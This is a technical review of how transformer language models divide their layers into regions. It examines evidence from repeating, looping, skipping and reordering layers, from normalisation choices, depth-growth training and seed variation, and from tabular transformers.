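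The argument for damping comes from numerical analysis, where many small steps follow a curve more accurately than one large step. But the layers after the block learned to work with the result of one large step, so a more accurate result need not help them. The researchers trained a toy network to illustrate this. Its error was 0.015 when it ran normally, 0.36 with two damped passes and 2.88 with two plain ones. Damping prevented most of the added error, but the unmodified network still had the lowest error.

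Damping seems to improve accuracy slightly in real language models. The researchers tested 45 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy rose by more than 0.3 points in 27 of them and changed by at most 0.3 points in another 12. The researchers describe the recipe as untuned, but they also list the best configuration found for each combination, so selection may have inflated some of the gains.

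A test on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct avoids this problem. The researchers used the depth rule to choose layers 22 to 24 of 48 before scoring anything, and looping them raised accuracy on all eight benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Such consistent gains are unlikely to be luck, so they are good evidence that a loop in the middle can help slightly. Showing that the middle is the best place would require a comparison with loops elsewhere in the same model.

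The size of the window matters as much as its position. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has 28 layers, looping the middle layer alone raised the average over 16 tasks by 0.18 points. Looping four layers raised it by 0.55, looping six lowered it by 0.82, and looping all 28 lowered it by 27.7. Only the last change is large. Still, Ng's best blocks had seven and eleven layers, so a researcher who looped that many middle layers in this model would probably have concluded that looping the middle lowers scores.

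### Averaging the extra passes

Lys and colleagues, whose plain loops lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy wherever they put them, averaged the looped states with the normal one instead. In their simplest version, the state after $t$ extra passes is

$$\hat h^{(t)} = \frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{i=0}^{t} h^{(i)}$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the block's normal output and each later $h^{(i)}$ comes from running the block on the previous average. They tried every block on WinoGrande, the pronoun-resolution test, and kept the best one for the other benchmarks. In Gemma-2-2B this was layers 10 to 13. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, the best blocks lay at roughly 40–60% of the depth.

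The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | +0.78 | +0.08 | +0.48 |
| ARC-Easy | −0.29 | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.59 | +0.34 | −0.09 |
| GSM8K | +0.98 | +0.06 | – |
| HellaSwag | +0.19 | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| MMLU | +0.56 | +0.25 | −0.55 |

Every change is smaller than the stated error of the score it belongs to. This doesn't settle the matter, because those errors mostly reflect the choice of questions, and the looped and normal models answered the same ones. The difference between them is therefore more certain than either score. Ten of the 12 changes for the Gemma models are positive, which suggests a real but tiny benefit. For Llama-3-8B, three of the five are negative. (Its MMLU score of 34.5% was not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so that test isn't informative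 about this model.)

These gains are too small to locate a region precisely. The stated error implies that WinoGrande has about 1,270 questions, so the gain of 0.78 points in Gemma-2-2B is ten more correct answers. Lys and colleagues chose the block that produced this gain from the 351 possible blocks in the 26-layer model. A neighbouring block could have scored highest if a few answers had been different.

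They also ran a control that replaced the change caused by looping with random noise of the same size. Accuracy stayed at or below the normal level on most tests. So the small benefit in the Gemma models seems to depend on the direction in which the loop moves the state, not just the distance.

The number of passes may explain part of the conflict between these results and Ng's. Ng ran each block twice, as did Westerhoff and colleagues, but Lys and colleagues ran it three times. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* reports that accuracy fell with each further plain pass and was down 17.7 points at six passes. Model size and normalisation also differ between the studies, so nobody can yet say why plain repetition helps some models and harms others.

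Even within one model, whether repetition helps depends on the test. Sukthanker and Cameron looked for a good place to loop layers in Qwen3-8B, the model in which Westerhoff and colleagues found a helpful block. Sukthanker and Cameron's loop added nine layer passes to the usual 36. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Neither gain was statistically significant ($p = 0.06$ and $p = 0.74$).

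They chose the position by perplexity on reasoning text, but found that many loops lowered perplexity only by making an overconfident model less certain. Perplexity heavily penalizes a model that gives 99% to a wrong token, so spreading the probability more evenly improves the score even if the model's top guess stays wrong. They corrected for this by rescaling each candidate's confidence before comparing the candidates. Without this correction, a map of helpful blocks could simply show which layers reduce confidence when they run twice.

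### Two boundaries in Qwen3-8B

The full sweep of Qwen3-8B locates a boundary between layers as well as a single best block. Westerhoff and colleagues repeated and removed each block in separate tests, and compared the next-token predictions that different layers' states would give. All three methods point to a boundary at layer 6, or 0.17 of the depth. Accuracy collapsed when they repeated or removed blocks that spanned it, and the layers' predictions changed sharply there.

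A second boundary appears at layer 25, a relative depth of 0.69. Beyond it, the layers' predictions resemble one another, and removing a block has little effect on accuracy. The small effect on accuracy probably depends on the benchmark, since the model only had to choose an option letter, and removing deep layers harmed its written solutions to GSM8K problems.

The agreement between representations and interventions is good evidence that Qwen3-8B has distinct regions, but its map doesn't match Ng's map of Qwen2-72B. In Qwen2-72B, repeating a long block that started near the beginning still improved arithmetic, as long as the block ended before about layer 60. In Qwen3-8B, repeating a block that starts before layer 6 and ends well after it ruins the model's accuracy. Some of the mismatch may come from differences between the tests, such as Ng's use of partial credit. Even so, the two models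 differ in which blocks are safe to repeat, as well as in which is best.

The boundary at layer 6 fits the idea that the early region spans a similar number of layers in every model. In four of the 32-layer models that Cheng and colleagues studied, the high-dimensional phase began around layer 6 or 7. In Ng's comparison of languages, the states of the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B stopped depending mainly on language after about layer 5. The relative depths are 0.17, about 0.2 and 0.08, so the three results agree more closely in layer number than in relative depth. But the three methods measure different things, so this agreement is at most suggestive.

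### A different program for each question

A fixed block applies the same extra computation to every input. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, instead looked for a separate sequence of layers for each question. They call such a sequence a program of layers, or Polar. In an eight-layer model, for example, the program

$$0,\ 1,\ \underline{2,\ 3},\ \underline{2,\ 3},\ 4,\ 6,\ 7$$

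repeats layers 2 and 3 and skips layer 5. If each edit skips or repeats a block of up to four layers, a 36-layer model allows 276 programs with one edit and about 34,000 combinations of two, so testing them all on every question is impractical.

Li and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. The search starts from the normal order of layers, tries an edit, runs the model and checks whether the answer is correct. It then divides its remaining attempts between edits that have worked and edits it has rarely tried. Each candidate program gets a score

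$$\frac{R}{v} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln V}{v}} - \lambda\,\frac{\text{layers run}}{D}$$

where $R$ is the number of successes, $v$ the number of visits to this candidate, $V$ the total number of attempts and $D$ the model's depth. The first term favours programs that have worked, the second favours neglected ones, and the third penalises long ones. The constants $c$ and $\lambda$ set the balance.

The researchers applied this to four models on DART-Math, a set of maths problems at five levels of difficulty. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the search found a program that answered correctly.

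| Model and level | Normal order | Skips only | Repeats only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, easiest | 37.7 | 45.3 | 55.0 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, hardest | 25.8 | 30.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, easiest | 42.3 | 67.1 | 70.3 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, hardest | 8.6 | 18.7 | 22.5 | 44.2 |

Many of the successful programs used fewer layer runs than normal. These shorter programs gave the right answer for 71.9% of the questions that a model normally answered correctly and 34.0% of those it normally got wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an extra pass helps by giving the model more time to reason.

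These percentages are much higher than the models could achieve in use, because the search checks each attempt against the correct answer. Suppose a random change to the layers has a 2% chance of producing the right answer by luck. After 100 different changes, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%. Allowing both skips and repeats should also beat allowing only one of them, because the search has more programs to try. The table shows how many questions at least one program can answer, but practical use would require picking that program without knowing the answer.

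Li and colleagues therefore trained a small network, called a router, to predict a program from the question alone. With one attempt per question, it raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on the easiest level from 48.9% to 54.6%. They report improvements in all four models, and on other subjects as well as maths.

### Many useful blocks in one model

Westerhoff and colleagues repeated the study with their own version of the search. They used the same four models plus Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B, so five of the six are Qwen models and the other is Llama-3.2-3B. They confirmed that repeating layers beats skipping them and that allowing both beats either alone. In most of the models, harder questions needed repetition more often.

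They then ranked the programs by how many questions each had solved and ran the top 100 at each level on every question. On average, at least one of the 100 solved the question 72% of the time, compared with 28% for the normal order. In a fairer comparison, with five attempts per side, the five best programs solved 43% of held-out questions and random sampling from the unmodified model solved 37%. Rearranging layers therefore gives more useful variety than sampling, but most of the apparent gain comes from having several attempts.

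In Qwen3-8B, the top 25 programs for one level each edit a single block. These blocks are spread over much of the stack but are mostly outside the areas around layers 6 and 25, the two boundaries from the sweep. In every model except Qwen3-32B, no single edit led to clearly more correct answers than the normal order did, but each edit helped with a different set of questions.

This offers a simple explanation for why Ng's best blocks were in different places in different models. If different blocks help with different questions, the best block depends on which questions the test contains. One block could score highest in one model because it happens to suit several of the 32 probes, and a different block could do so in another model, even if the two models have similar regions.

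In all six models, edits are consistently more common at some positions than at others. This supports the coarse claim that where a model is edited matters. It doesn't establish that layer 20 in one model corresponds to any particular layer in another, which Westerhoff and colleagues list as an open question. Within Qwen3-32B, the positions also change with question difficulty. Programs for easier questions skip layers at a few places, while those for harder questions repeat layers throughout the stack. If reasoning happened in a single region, one would expect the repeats for harder questions to be concentrated there.

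The length of the edits doesn't show how large any unit is either, because it depends on the search method. Li and colleagues found that 57.7% of the segments in successful programs were a single layer long. Westerhoff and colleagues found 21–38% in five of the six models with their own search, but 70–81% with Li and colleagues' search, probably because that search tries multi-layer edits only as its first step.

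### What the gains consist of

The router improved reasoning less than its gains suggested. Under the original prompt, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B often failed to answer in the required format. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the router helped these two models by correcting the format, and that applying one fixed program to every question helped more. A prompt with one worked example also fixed the formatting. With that prompt and the normal layer order, both models scored higher than Li and colleagues had reported with the router.

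Once the prompt had fixed the format, a router trained on the new search results always ranked the normal order first in all six models. Its five top-ranked orders together still mostly beat five sampled answers, but it couldn't select the right one for a given question. Format repair doesn't explain everything, because Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen1.5-MoE had no format failure to repair, and the reproduction could not match the accuracy Li and colleagues reported for them.

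One fixed program, which rearranged a few of Qwen3-32B's layers, raised its accuracy on the fourth level of difficulty from 16.6% to 33.5%. However, the test allowed only 50 tokens per answer, and the original model often ran out before finishing. The outputs show that the altered model answered sooner, so more of its answers counted. The gain therefore doesn't show that the model's ability at maths doubled.

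On MMLU-Pro, some programs worked by changing which letter the model preferred. To test this in Qwen3-8B, Westerhoff and colleagues shuffled the options without changing their content. Programs that had corrected wrong answers then did worse than the normal model, whose accuracy hardly changed. A router trained on this benchmark kept proposing the same five programs, three of which gave the same letter almost every time. Combining the normal model's answer with four fixed letters worked just as well. The best block in the Qwen3-8B sweep also ranked first because of its MMLU-Pro results, so the shuffling test matters for that block too.

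Where the format is sound, programs seem mainly to correct answers that were nearly right. Westerhoff and colleagues had another language model judge how close each wrong answer was to the correct one. In every model, the search corrected close answers about 1.5 times as often as unrelated ones. A close answer might have only one wrong digit, which a small change in the hidden state could be enough to fix. But the search also corrected some unrelated answers, so near misses can't explain all the successes.

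The corrections are also fragile. Westerhoff and colleagues took programs that had corrected a wrong answer with at least two edits, and undid one edit at a time. The answer became wrong again in 45% of cases in Qwen3-32B and in 67% in Qwen1.5-MoE, with the other models in between. The rate hardly varied with difficulty in most models. We would expect this fragility if the edits nudge the state until the right answer happens to come out, but also if two edits each did necessary work, so this result alone can't distinguish luck from a two-part repair.

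Ng's results need the same checks, even though he didn't use the leaderboard questions to choose his block. To score MATH, for example, a program first has to find the final answer in the model's text. If repeating a block improves how a model states its answers, scores could rise on many benchmarks without any change in reasoning.

### From a helpful place to a function

Ng infers from his maps that the middle layers do the model's reasoning, but the maps also depend on which layers can tolerate repetition. A block can benefit from a second pass only if it can process its own output and later layers can process the result. The first layers can't process their own output because they need input close to token embeddings. Repeating them would ruin a model's answers even if they did half of its reasoning, so their absence from the helpful blocks isn't evidence about what they do.

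The gains aren't clearly specific to reasoning either. Ng's leaderboard gains were largest in maths and multi-step reasoning, but nearly all the gain in his final tests of Qwen3.5-27B was in rating emotions. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* reports its largest and most reliable gains on knowledge-heavy multiple-choice tests, and describes the loop as a "knowledge refiner". It used damped passes, so this isn't direct evidence about plain repetition, but it suggests that extra computation in the middle layers can help a model state what it already knows.

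A second pass could improve reasoning scores without performing another step of reasoning. Suppose that after one pass the wrong answer leads the right one by 0.2 just before the softmax, and that the block normally shifts the balance by 0.5 towards the right answer. If the second pass adds the same update again, and later layers pass it on unchanged, the right answer now leads by 0.3. This would also explain why wrong answers are easier to correct when the margin is small. The random-noise control of Lys and colleagues can't rule this out, because random noise matches the update's size but not its direction.

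One could test this by doubling the block's update without running the block again, and comparing

$$h + 2F(h) \qquad\text{with}\qquad h + F(h) + F\big(h + F(h)\big)$$

If the real second pass through the block and the control raise accuracy equally, the second pass computes nothing new. If only the real second pass helps when the options are shuffled and the prompt fixes the answer format, the block must be doing something useful with its own output. That result would be much better evidence for Ng's account than the block's location, and researchers could run the same comparison in any model where they have found a block that helps when repeated.

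## How architecture and training change the regions

Qwen2-72B and Qwen3-8B differ in which blocks they can safely run twice, but they also differ in depth, width and training data, so comparing them can't show which of these differences is responsible. A controlled comparison trains two models that differ in only one respect. These experiments take a lot of compute, so most use small models, but they give the best evidence of what changes a region's position.

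### Why late layers change the state so little

In a pre-norm model, each layer normalises its input but adds its output to the residual stream at full size. Nothing shrinks the stream again, so it tends to grow. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple derivation. Suppose that each layer adds an update $u_l$ of length 1 and that the updates point in unrelated directions. The expected squared length of their sum is then

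$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big\|\sum_{l=1}^{L}u_l\Big\|^2\Big] = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}\big[\|u_l\|^2\big] = L$$

so the state has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. After four updates the length is 2, and a fifth update turns the state by about 27 degrees. After 64 updates the length is 8, and one more update turns it by only 7 degrees. To have as much influence as an early layer, a late one would have to write a much longer vector.

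Because each layer normalises its input, it receives the direction of the state but not its length. If the direction barely changes, neighbouring late layers receive almost the same input. *ResiDual* (2023) proves, under similar assumptions, that the difference between the normalised inputs of layers $k$ and $k+1$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, and that adding one more layer to a deep $N$-layer model changes its output by about $1/\sqrt{N}$.

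Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that this growth also weakens learning in the deep layers. They look at how a layer's output responds to a small change in its input:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big(x + f(\text{Norm}(x))\big) = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\text{Norm}(x)}\,\frac{\partial\,\text{Norm}(x)}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{Norm}(x)}{\partial x} \approx \frac{1}{\sigma}I$$

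Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the state's entries. As $\sigma$ grows, the second term shrinks and leaves only $I$, so the layer passes its input on almost unchanged. In Llama-2-7B, the measured derivatives do get closer to the identity with depth.

The paper's abstract says that the variance $\sigma^2$ grows exponentially, but its proof only places the growth somewhere between linear and exponential. The formula in the proof multiplies the variance by roughly $1 + 1/\sigma_k$ at layer $k$. Taken as an exact equation, that gives

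$$\sigma_{k+1}^2 = \sigma_k^2 + \sigma_k$$

so $\sigma$ rises by about half a unit per layer, and the variance grows roughly as the square of the depth. On this reading, late layers gradually lose influence and there is no particular depth at which they become idle. This fits the finding of Gromov and colleagues that a model's loss on ordinary text rises steadily with every layer removed.

Models can partly compensate by writing larger updates in later layers. *Learning in Compact Spaces* reports that layer outputs grow with depth, and suggests that the normalisation's learned scaling factors are responsible. But the compensation seems incomplete. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained pre-norm models of the same width but different depths, and found that as depth increased, the variance at the last layer rose and the layers became less effective.

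### Moving the normalisation

The original transformer of 2017 used post-norm, which normalises the sum of a layer's input and its output:

$$\text{post-norm: } \text{Norm}(x + f(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{pre-norm: } x + f(\text{Norm}(x))$$

Normalising the state after every layer resets its length, so a late layer can change it as much as an early one. But each normalisation also multiplies the gradient by about $1/\sigma$ on the backward pass, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the state before it is normalised. If $\sigma$ is above 1, little of the gradient reaches the early layers.

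Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, trained two 12-layer models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalised. They then removed one layer at a time and measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test. In the pre-norm model, removing almost any layer after the first lowered accuracy only slightly. In the post-norm model, removing any of layers 0 to 7 had little effect, but layers 9 to 11 were critical. Yet the two models were about equally good at predicting text, with perplexities of 26.8 and 27.0.

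This is strong evidence that the locations of fragile and tolerant layers depend on the architecture. The post-norm model didn't have the fragile first layer that Lad and colleagues found in all 16 of their models. Someone who had studied only pre-norm models would have chosen the wrong layers to delete.

The result has two limitations. The training signal in the early layers of the post-norm model was very weak at first, so those layers may have been easy to remove because they had learned little. The comparison also can't be extended to larger models with the same recipe, because post-norm training failed at 250 million parameters, with a perplexity above 1,400.

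*Mix-LN* also finds a similar contrast between two released models. Removing early layers does little harm to the post-norm model BERT-Large, while removing late layers does little harm to Llama-2-7B. But BERT was trained on different text to fill in missing words, and was tested on a different benchmark, so this comparison is much weaker evidence about normalisation. *The Curse of Depth* repeats the 130-million-parameter comparison with the same design and several of the same authors, so it isn't independent confirmation.

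### Making the deep layers do more

If deep layers matter less because the residual stream grows, limiting that growth should make them more important. Sun, Song and colleagues tested this with LayerNorm Scaling, which keeps pre-norm but multiplies the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Deeper layers receive smaller inputs and so add smaller updates, which slows the stream's growth. In a 130-million-parameter model, the variance at the last layer fell from as much as 175 to about 25.

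The scaled models predicted text better, with perplexity falling from 17.0 to 15.7 at 1 billion parameters. In the 130-million-parameter model, removing deep layers did more damage than it did without the scaling, and the damage was spread more evenly over the stack. A single factor in the normalisation was therefore enough to make the model less tolerant of losing deep layers.

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, found the opposite when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same scaling. Its predictions settled at an earlier layer than the ordinary model's, and its loss was slightly higher (1.97 compared with 1.96).

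The amount of training might explain part of the conflict. Kapl and colleagues trained on 400 billion tokens, or about 235 per parameter, while the 130-million-parameter model had about 17 per parameter. If the scaling mainly helps deep layers learn sooner, longer training could remove the advantage. But Sun, Song and colleagues also report lower loss for a 60-million-parameter model with more than 300 tokens per parameter, so training length can't be the whole explanation. They also warn that the scaling works less well with a common weight initialization. The two groups also measured different things, since one deleted layers and the other decoded predictions from intermediate states.

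*LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models with up to 512 layers and found that the depth at which they stopped improving depended on the normalisation method. Post-norm training diverged at 192 layers and above. LayerNorm Scaling and peri-norm, which normalises a layer's output as well as its input, got worse beyond 96 layers. Pre-norm kept improving up to 256 layers but was worse at 512. The paper promotes a competing method and trained only one model per method at 512 layers, but tuning the learning rate separately for each method led to similar conclusions.

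Most released language models have 100 layers or fewer, well within the range where this study found that extra pre-norm layers still help. Removing a single late layer that changes the state by a few degrees may seem to have little effect, but a model trained without that layer would still predict text less well.

### Growing a model from the middle

Kapl and colleagues mainly studied a change to the training schedule rather than the architecture. Their models grow from four layers to 24 in five steps of four layers each. At each step, the researchers copy layers from the middle of the model, insert the copies next to the originals, and continue training, so the copies gradually diverge. An earlier method, MIDAS, divides the existing layers into blocks of four and copies the middle block. The researchers' own version, LIDAS, copies the four layers around the exact midpoint.

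The model has fewer layers for much of its training, so it takes about a fifth less compute to train than an ordinary 24-layer model. The finished model has the same architecture as the ordinary one and has seen the same kind of data, so any difference in the regions must come from the training schedule or from ordinary variation between runs.

*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ordinary and LIDAS models had the same loss, 1.96. But LIDAS scored 18.2% on maths word problems, compared with 13.6% for the ordinary model, and 48.0% on a set of simple reasoning tasks, compared with 34.6%. In one of these tasks, the model reads a list of assignments, such as a = 3 and c = a, and must give the value of c.

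Growth also changed which layers mattered. The 2025 study trained a small decoder for each layer to see how early a model reaches its answer. On the assignment task, the ordinary model reached roughly its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving until the last layer. So pre-norm alone does not limit the last quarter of the layers to small refinements.

The researchers then swapped neighbouring blocks of one, two, four or eight layers in the 2025 models. Swapping single layers did little harm to any of the models, except near the input. With larger blocks, the ordinary model's accuracy soon collapsed, while the grown models tolerated swaps of blocks of up to four layers fairly well. The grown models stayed above chance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, even when eight-layer blocks in the middle were swapped.

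Reversing four consecutive layers hurt the grown models much more than swapping two pairs of layers, although both changes move four layers. The damage was worst when the four layers straddled the boundary between two of the blocks added during growth. Each layer within a block had a recognisable role. The third layer drew directly on the output of almost all earlier layers. Skipping the second layer disrupted later computations more than skipping the others, and the disruption was often greatest in the third layer.

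These blocks come closer to being multi-layer units than anything in Ng's experiments. They have boundaries, their internal order matters, and the model can run them in a different order with little loss. But the boundaries fall at multiples of four because the researchers added four layers at a time, and a model grown six layers at a time would presumably have different ones. The result shows that a transformer can contain such units but counts against the idea that all transformers have them at the same relative depths.

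### Repeating layers in grown and ordinary models

*From Growing to Looping* also tested Ng's kind of repetition on these models, running a four-layer block from the middle of the network again without further training. On a word-copying task, this raised the grown models' accuracy to as much as twice its normal level. The ordinary model rarely benefited. One extra pass gave most of the gain, two usually gave the highest score, and further passes often lowered it.

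Whether repetition helps therefore depends on how a model was trained, even when its architecture and data stay the same. This could explain some of the disagreement between the repetition studies, because they used released models that differ in many details of training. However, copying words is a narrow task, and the gains on the other simple tasks were sometimes smaller.

In a further experiment, the researchers let the models adapt to repetition by running one four-layer block twice during a final phase of training on maths-heavy text. They tried each of the six blocks in turn. In both the ordinary model and LIDAS, layers 8 to 11 and layers 12 to 15 were among the best choices. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after this phase.

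| Block run twice | Relative depth | Ordinary model | LIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.6% | 13.3% |
| Layers 8–11 | 0.33–0.50 | 12.6% | 17.4% |
| Layers 12–15 | 0.50–0.67 | 11.8% | 15.5% |

GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so each score has a standard error of about one point, and the gap between the two blocks is too small to choose one with confidence. But a location near the middle worked best for both training schedules, while the size of the gain differed, so the best location seems to depend less on the schedule than the gain does, at least in this one pair.

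### Models with a loop from the start

A looped model runs the same layers several times, during training as well as in use, and its designer can choose which layers to loop. *From Growing to Looping* compares two models that each have 12 distinct layers and make 24 layer passes. One runs the whole stack of 12 layers twice, while the other runs its first four layers once, its middle block of four layers four times, and its last four layers once.

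| Model | Distinct layers | Layer passes | Loss | Facts from memory | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 18.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 2.01 | 17.3 | 5.4 | 35.4 |
| Whole stack looped | 12 | 24 | 2.07 | 15.3 | 3.3 | 41.2 |
| Middle looped | 12 | 24 | 2.05 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 39.9 |
| Four layers looped | 4 | 24 | 2.12 | 15.1 | 3.4 | 33.8 |

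The model that looped only its middle layers did better than the one that looped the whole stack on six of the paper's seven measures, all except simple reasoning. This suggests that separate start and end layers are useful, although the two models also differ in how many times the loop runs. The looped-middle model had a higher loss than the ordinary 12-layer model, so the extra passes helped with some tasks rather than with prediction in general.

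Separate start and end layers also made the looped model more robust. Swapping one layer in the middle badly damaged the model that looped four layers six times, but it affected the model with separate start and end layers about as much as the ordinary, non-looped model.

The designer imposed the three-part division on these looped models, so their success shows that the division works, but not that a model would develop it on its own. The same caution applies to the four-layer rhythm that the researchers found in how much each attention part adds to the stream. This rhythm is almost guaranteed in a looped model because the same weights repeat every four layers. It is more interesting in the grown models, because the copied layers kept it even though they were free to diverge.

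### Seeds, training time and fine-tuning

Two training runs with the same architecture and recipe still produce different models if they start from different random weights or use the training data in a different order. Every comparison of model families has to account for the size of this difference. If the region boundaries in two such runs differ by a tenth of the model's depth, this variation is enough to explain a similar gap between Llama and Qwen.

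*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) provides the models for such a test. It adds nine training runs with new random seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, making ten runs per size with the originals. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two 410-million-parameter runs whose loss spiked during training.

Individual answers varied more than accuracy did. The researchers measured agreement between seeds by Cohen's kappa,

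$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, $\kappa$ was about 0.5 on two science tests. If chance agreement is 25%, this means that two runs gave the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Since different repeated blocks tend to help with different questions, the best block could well vary between seeds too.

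The study also trained probes to extract grammar, topic and other information from the hidden states, and their results were stable across seeds. But each probe uses a weighted combination of all the layers, so its accuracy doesn't show which layers hold the information. Comparing the layer weights between seeds would give a first indication. Repeating the deletion tests on all ten runs would be better, and is possible because the models are public.

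Regions can also change during a single run. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) measures how much layers produce together that they don't produce separately. For two layers $A$ and $B$, the idea comes to

$$\text{joint effect} = F(A,B) - F(A) - F(B) + F(\varnothing)$$

where $F$ is the model's output with only the listed layers active. If the layers contribute independently, the result is zero. In saved versions of Pythia, OLMo and Amber models, these joint effects grew during pretraining relative to what the layers wrote. Removing the joint component did consistently more damage than removing a random direction of the same size.

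Layers come to depend on one another during training, so two models at different points in training could differ for that reason alone. The paper also found that similarity between representations cannot replace this measure.

Post-training may leave most of the layer-block structure in place, but the evidence is indirect. Neither Wolfram and Schein's comparison of Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version nor the effective-depth measurements on Qwen2.5 show whether the same layers still matter for mathematics after post-training. Deleting the same layers from a model before and after reinforcement learning, and comparing its scores on the same maths questions, would test this.

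### What models of tables suggest about the two ends

The first layers of mixture-of-experts language models can be fragile too, but these models still predict text. Models with a different task are a better test of how the task affects the regions. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) studied six transformers that make predictions from tables. Each receives rows with known labels, such as patients with and without a disease, and predicts the labels of new rows without changing its weights. The order of the rows doesn't matter, and developers usually train these models on synthetic tables.

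The researchers skipped, repeated and swapped layers on 49 datasets with two possible labels. In most of the models, skipping an early layer did the most damage, as it does in language models. Skipping a middle or late layer did little damage. Compared with language models, the last layer was much less important, and swapping layers did considerably more harm.

Four of the six models had visible blocks of layers with similar hidden states. Skipping a middle or late layer often made predictions decoded from the following layers worse at first, but they then recovered. The skipped layer had therefore contributed to the predictions, but later layers could make up for its loss.

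TabICL and LimiX-2M tolerated the loss of early layers better than the other models. Both process the table more thoroughly before it reaches the main stack. The larger LimiX-16M lacks the special preprocessing of LimiX-2M and depends more on its first layers. Balef and colleagues conclude that early layers mainly convert the encoded input into a form the rest of the stack can use. Lad and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the fragile first layer of language models.

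The comparison between the LimiX models isn't controlled, because they also differ in size. Still, it suggests that a language model with a stronger input encoder should depend less on its first layer, even if the rest of its architecture stays the same. Researchers could test this prediction.

The finding that the last layer is unimportant is harder to interpret. A language model may need more computation to turn its state into a prediction, because it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, while the table model here chooses between two labels. The metric could also explain part of the contrast, because the study reports ROC-AUC, which depends only on whether rows with one label score higher than rows with the other. If two positive rows score 0.9 and 0.8 and two negative rows score 0.7 and 0.6, the ROC-AUC is perfect, even though a cutoff of 0.5 would label all four rows positive.

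A last layer that corrected the cutoff would therefore look useless by this measure. When Balef and colleagues decoded predictions layer by layer, they did see late jumps in balanced accuracy, which depends on the cutoff. Repeating the deletions with balanced accuracy would show how much of the difference from language models is real.

The researchers also trained three small table models from scratch: one with six layers, one with a single layer, and one with a single layer that ran up to six times. The looped layer performed almost as well as the six layers, while the single layer without looping did clearly worse. For this task and at this scale, the layers apparently don't need different weights. The language models in *From Growing to Looping* did worse when they shared weights so heavily. With four layers looped six times, the loss was 2.12 instead of 1.96, and the score for recalling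 facts fell from 18.6 to 15.1. One likely reason is that a language model has to store facts in its weights, while a table model finds most of what it needs in the table.

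## Whether regions separate more clearly as models grow

Architecture and training schedule can change the regions even in models of the same size, and size might change them too. Ng reports that in smaller models he found no block that improved performance across tasks when repeated. He infers that reading, reasoning and writing share the same layers until a model is large enough to separate them.

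He doesn't measure entanglement, though, or compare models that differ only in size. He also doesn't say how small a model must be to count as "smaller". In *LLM Neuroanatomy II* he lists Phi-3, a family of 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, among the models that contain circuits. In the same post he presents Qwen3.5-27B as a test of whether the structure survives in a more compact model. Repetition helped, which he took as a sign that the structure is robust. But a failure would have fitted his entanglement claim, so neither result could have counted against his account.

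A small model might also lack a broadly helpful block because it is too weak at arithmetic. If it gets almost no credit for cube roots of 11-digit numbers, repeating any block is unlikely to raise its arithmetic score much. No block could then help with both tasks, however distinct the model's regions were.

Some smaller models do seem to have such a block. Repeating layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B raised its average accuracy over six subjects, though part of that gain may come from a change in which answer letters the model tends to pick. The 24-layer models that Kapl and colleagues grew from the middle also had such a block, but their ordinary model of the same size did not. A training schedule can therefore produce a broadly helpful block without making the model larger.

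### A possible measure of entanglement

One could test Ng's claim by using his maps to compute the correlation, across all blocks, between the gain on arithmetic and the gain on emotion ratings. If a single reasoning region serves both tasks, blocks that help with one should help with the other. If Ng's claim is right, this correlation should then rise with model size. Nobody seems to have published this calculation for a series of model sizes, although Ng has released his code and questions.

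The calculation should exclude the first and last layers. Repeating either group lowers both scores, so these layers alone would produce a high correlation in almost any model.

Noise is a further problem, because it lowers the correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_E}$$

Here $\rho_A$ and $\rho_E$ are the reliabilities of the arithmetic and emotion maps, meaning how well two maps of the same task agree when made from different questions. With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the observed correlation would be only 0.54. If small models have noisier maps, the observed correlation would rise with size even if the regions stayed the same. Making each map twice with different questions would give the reliabilities needed to correct for this.

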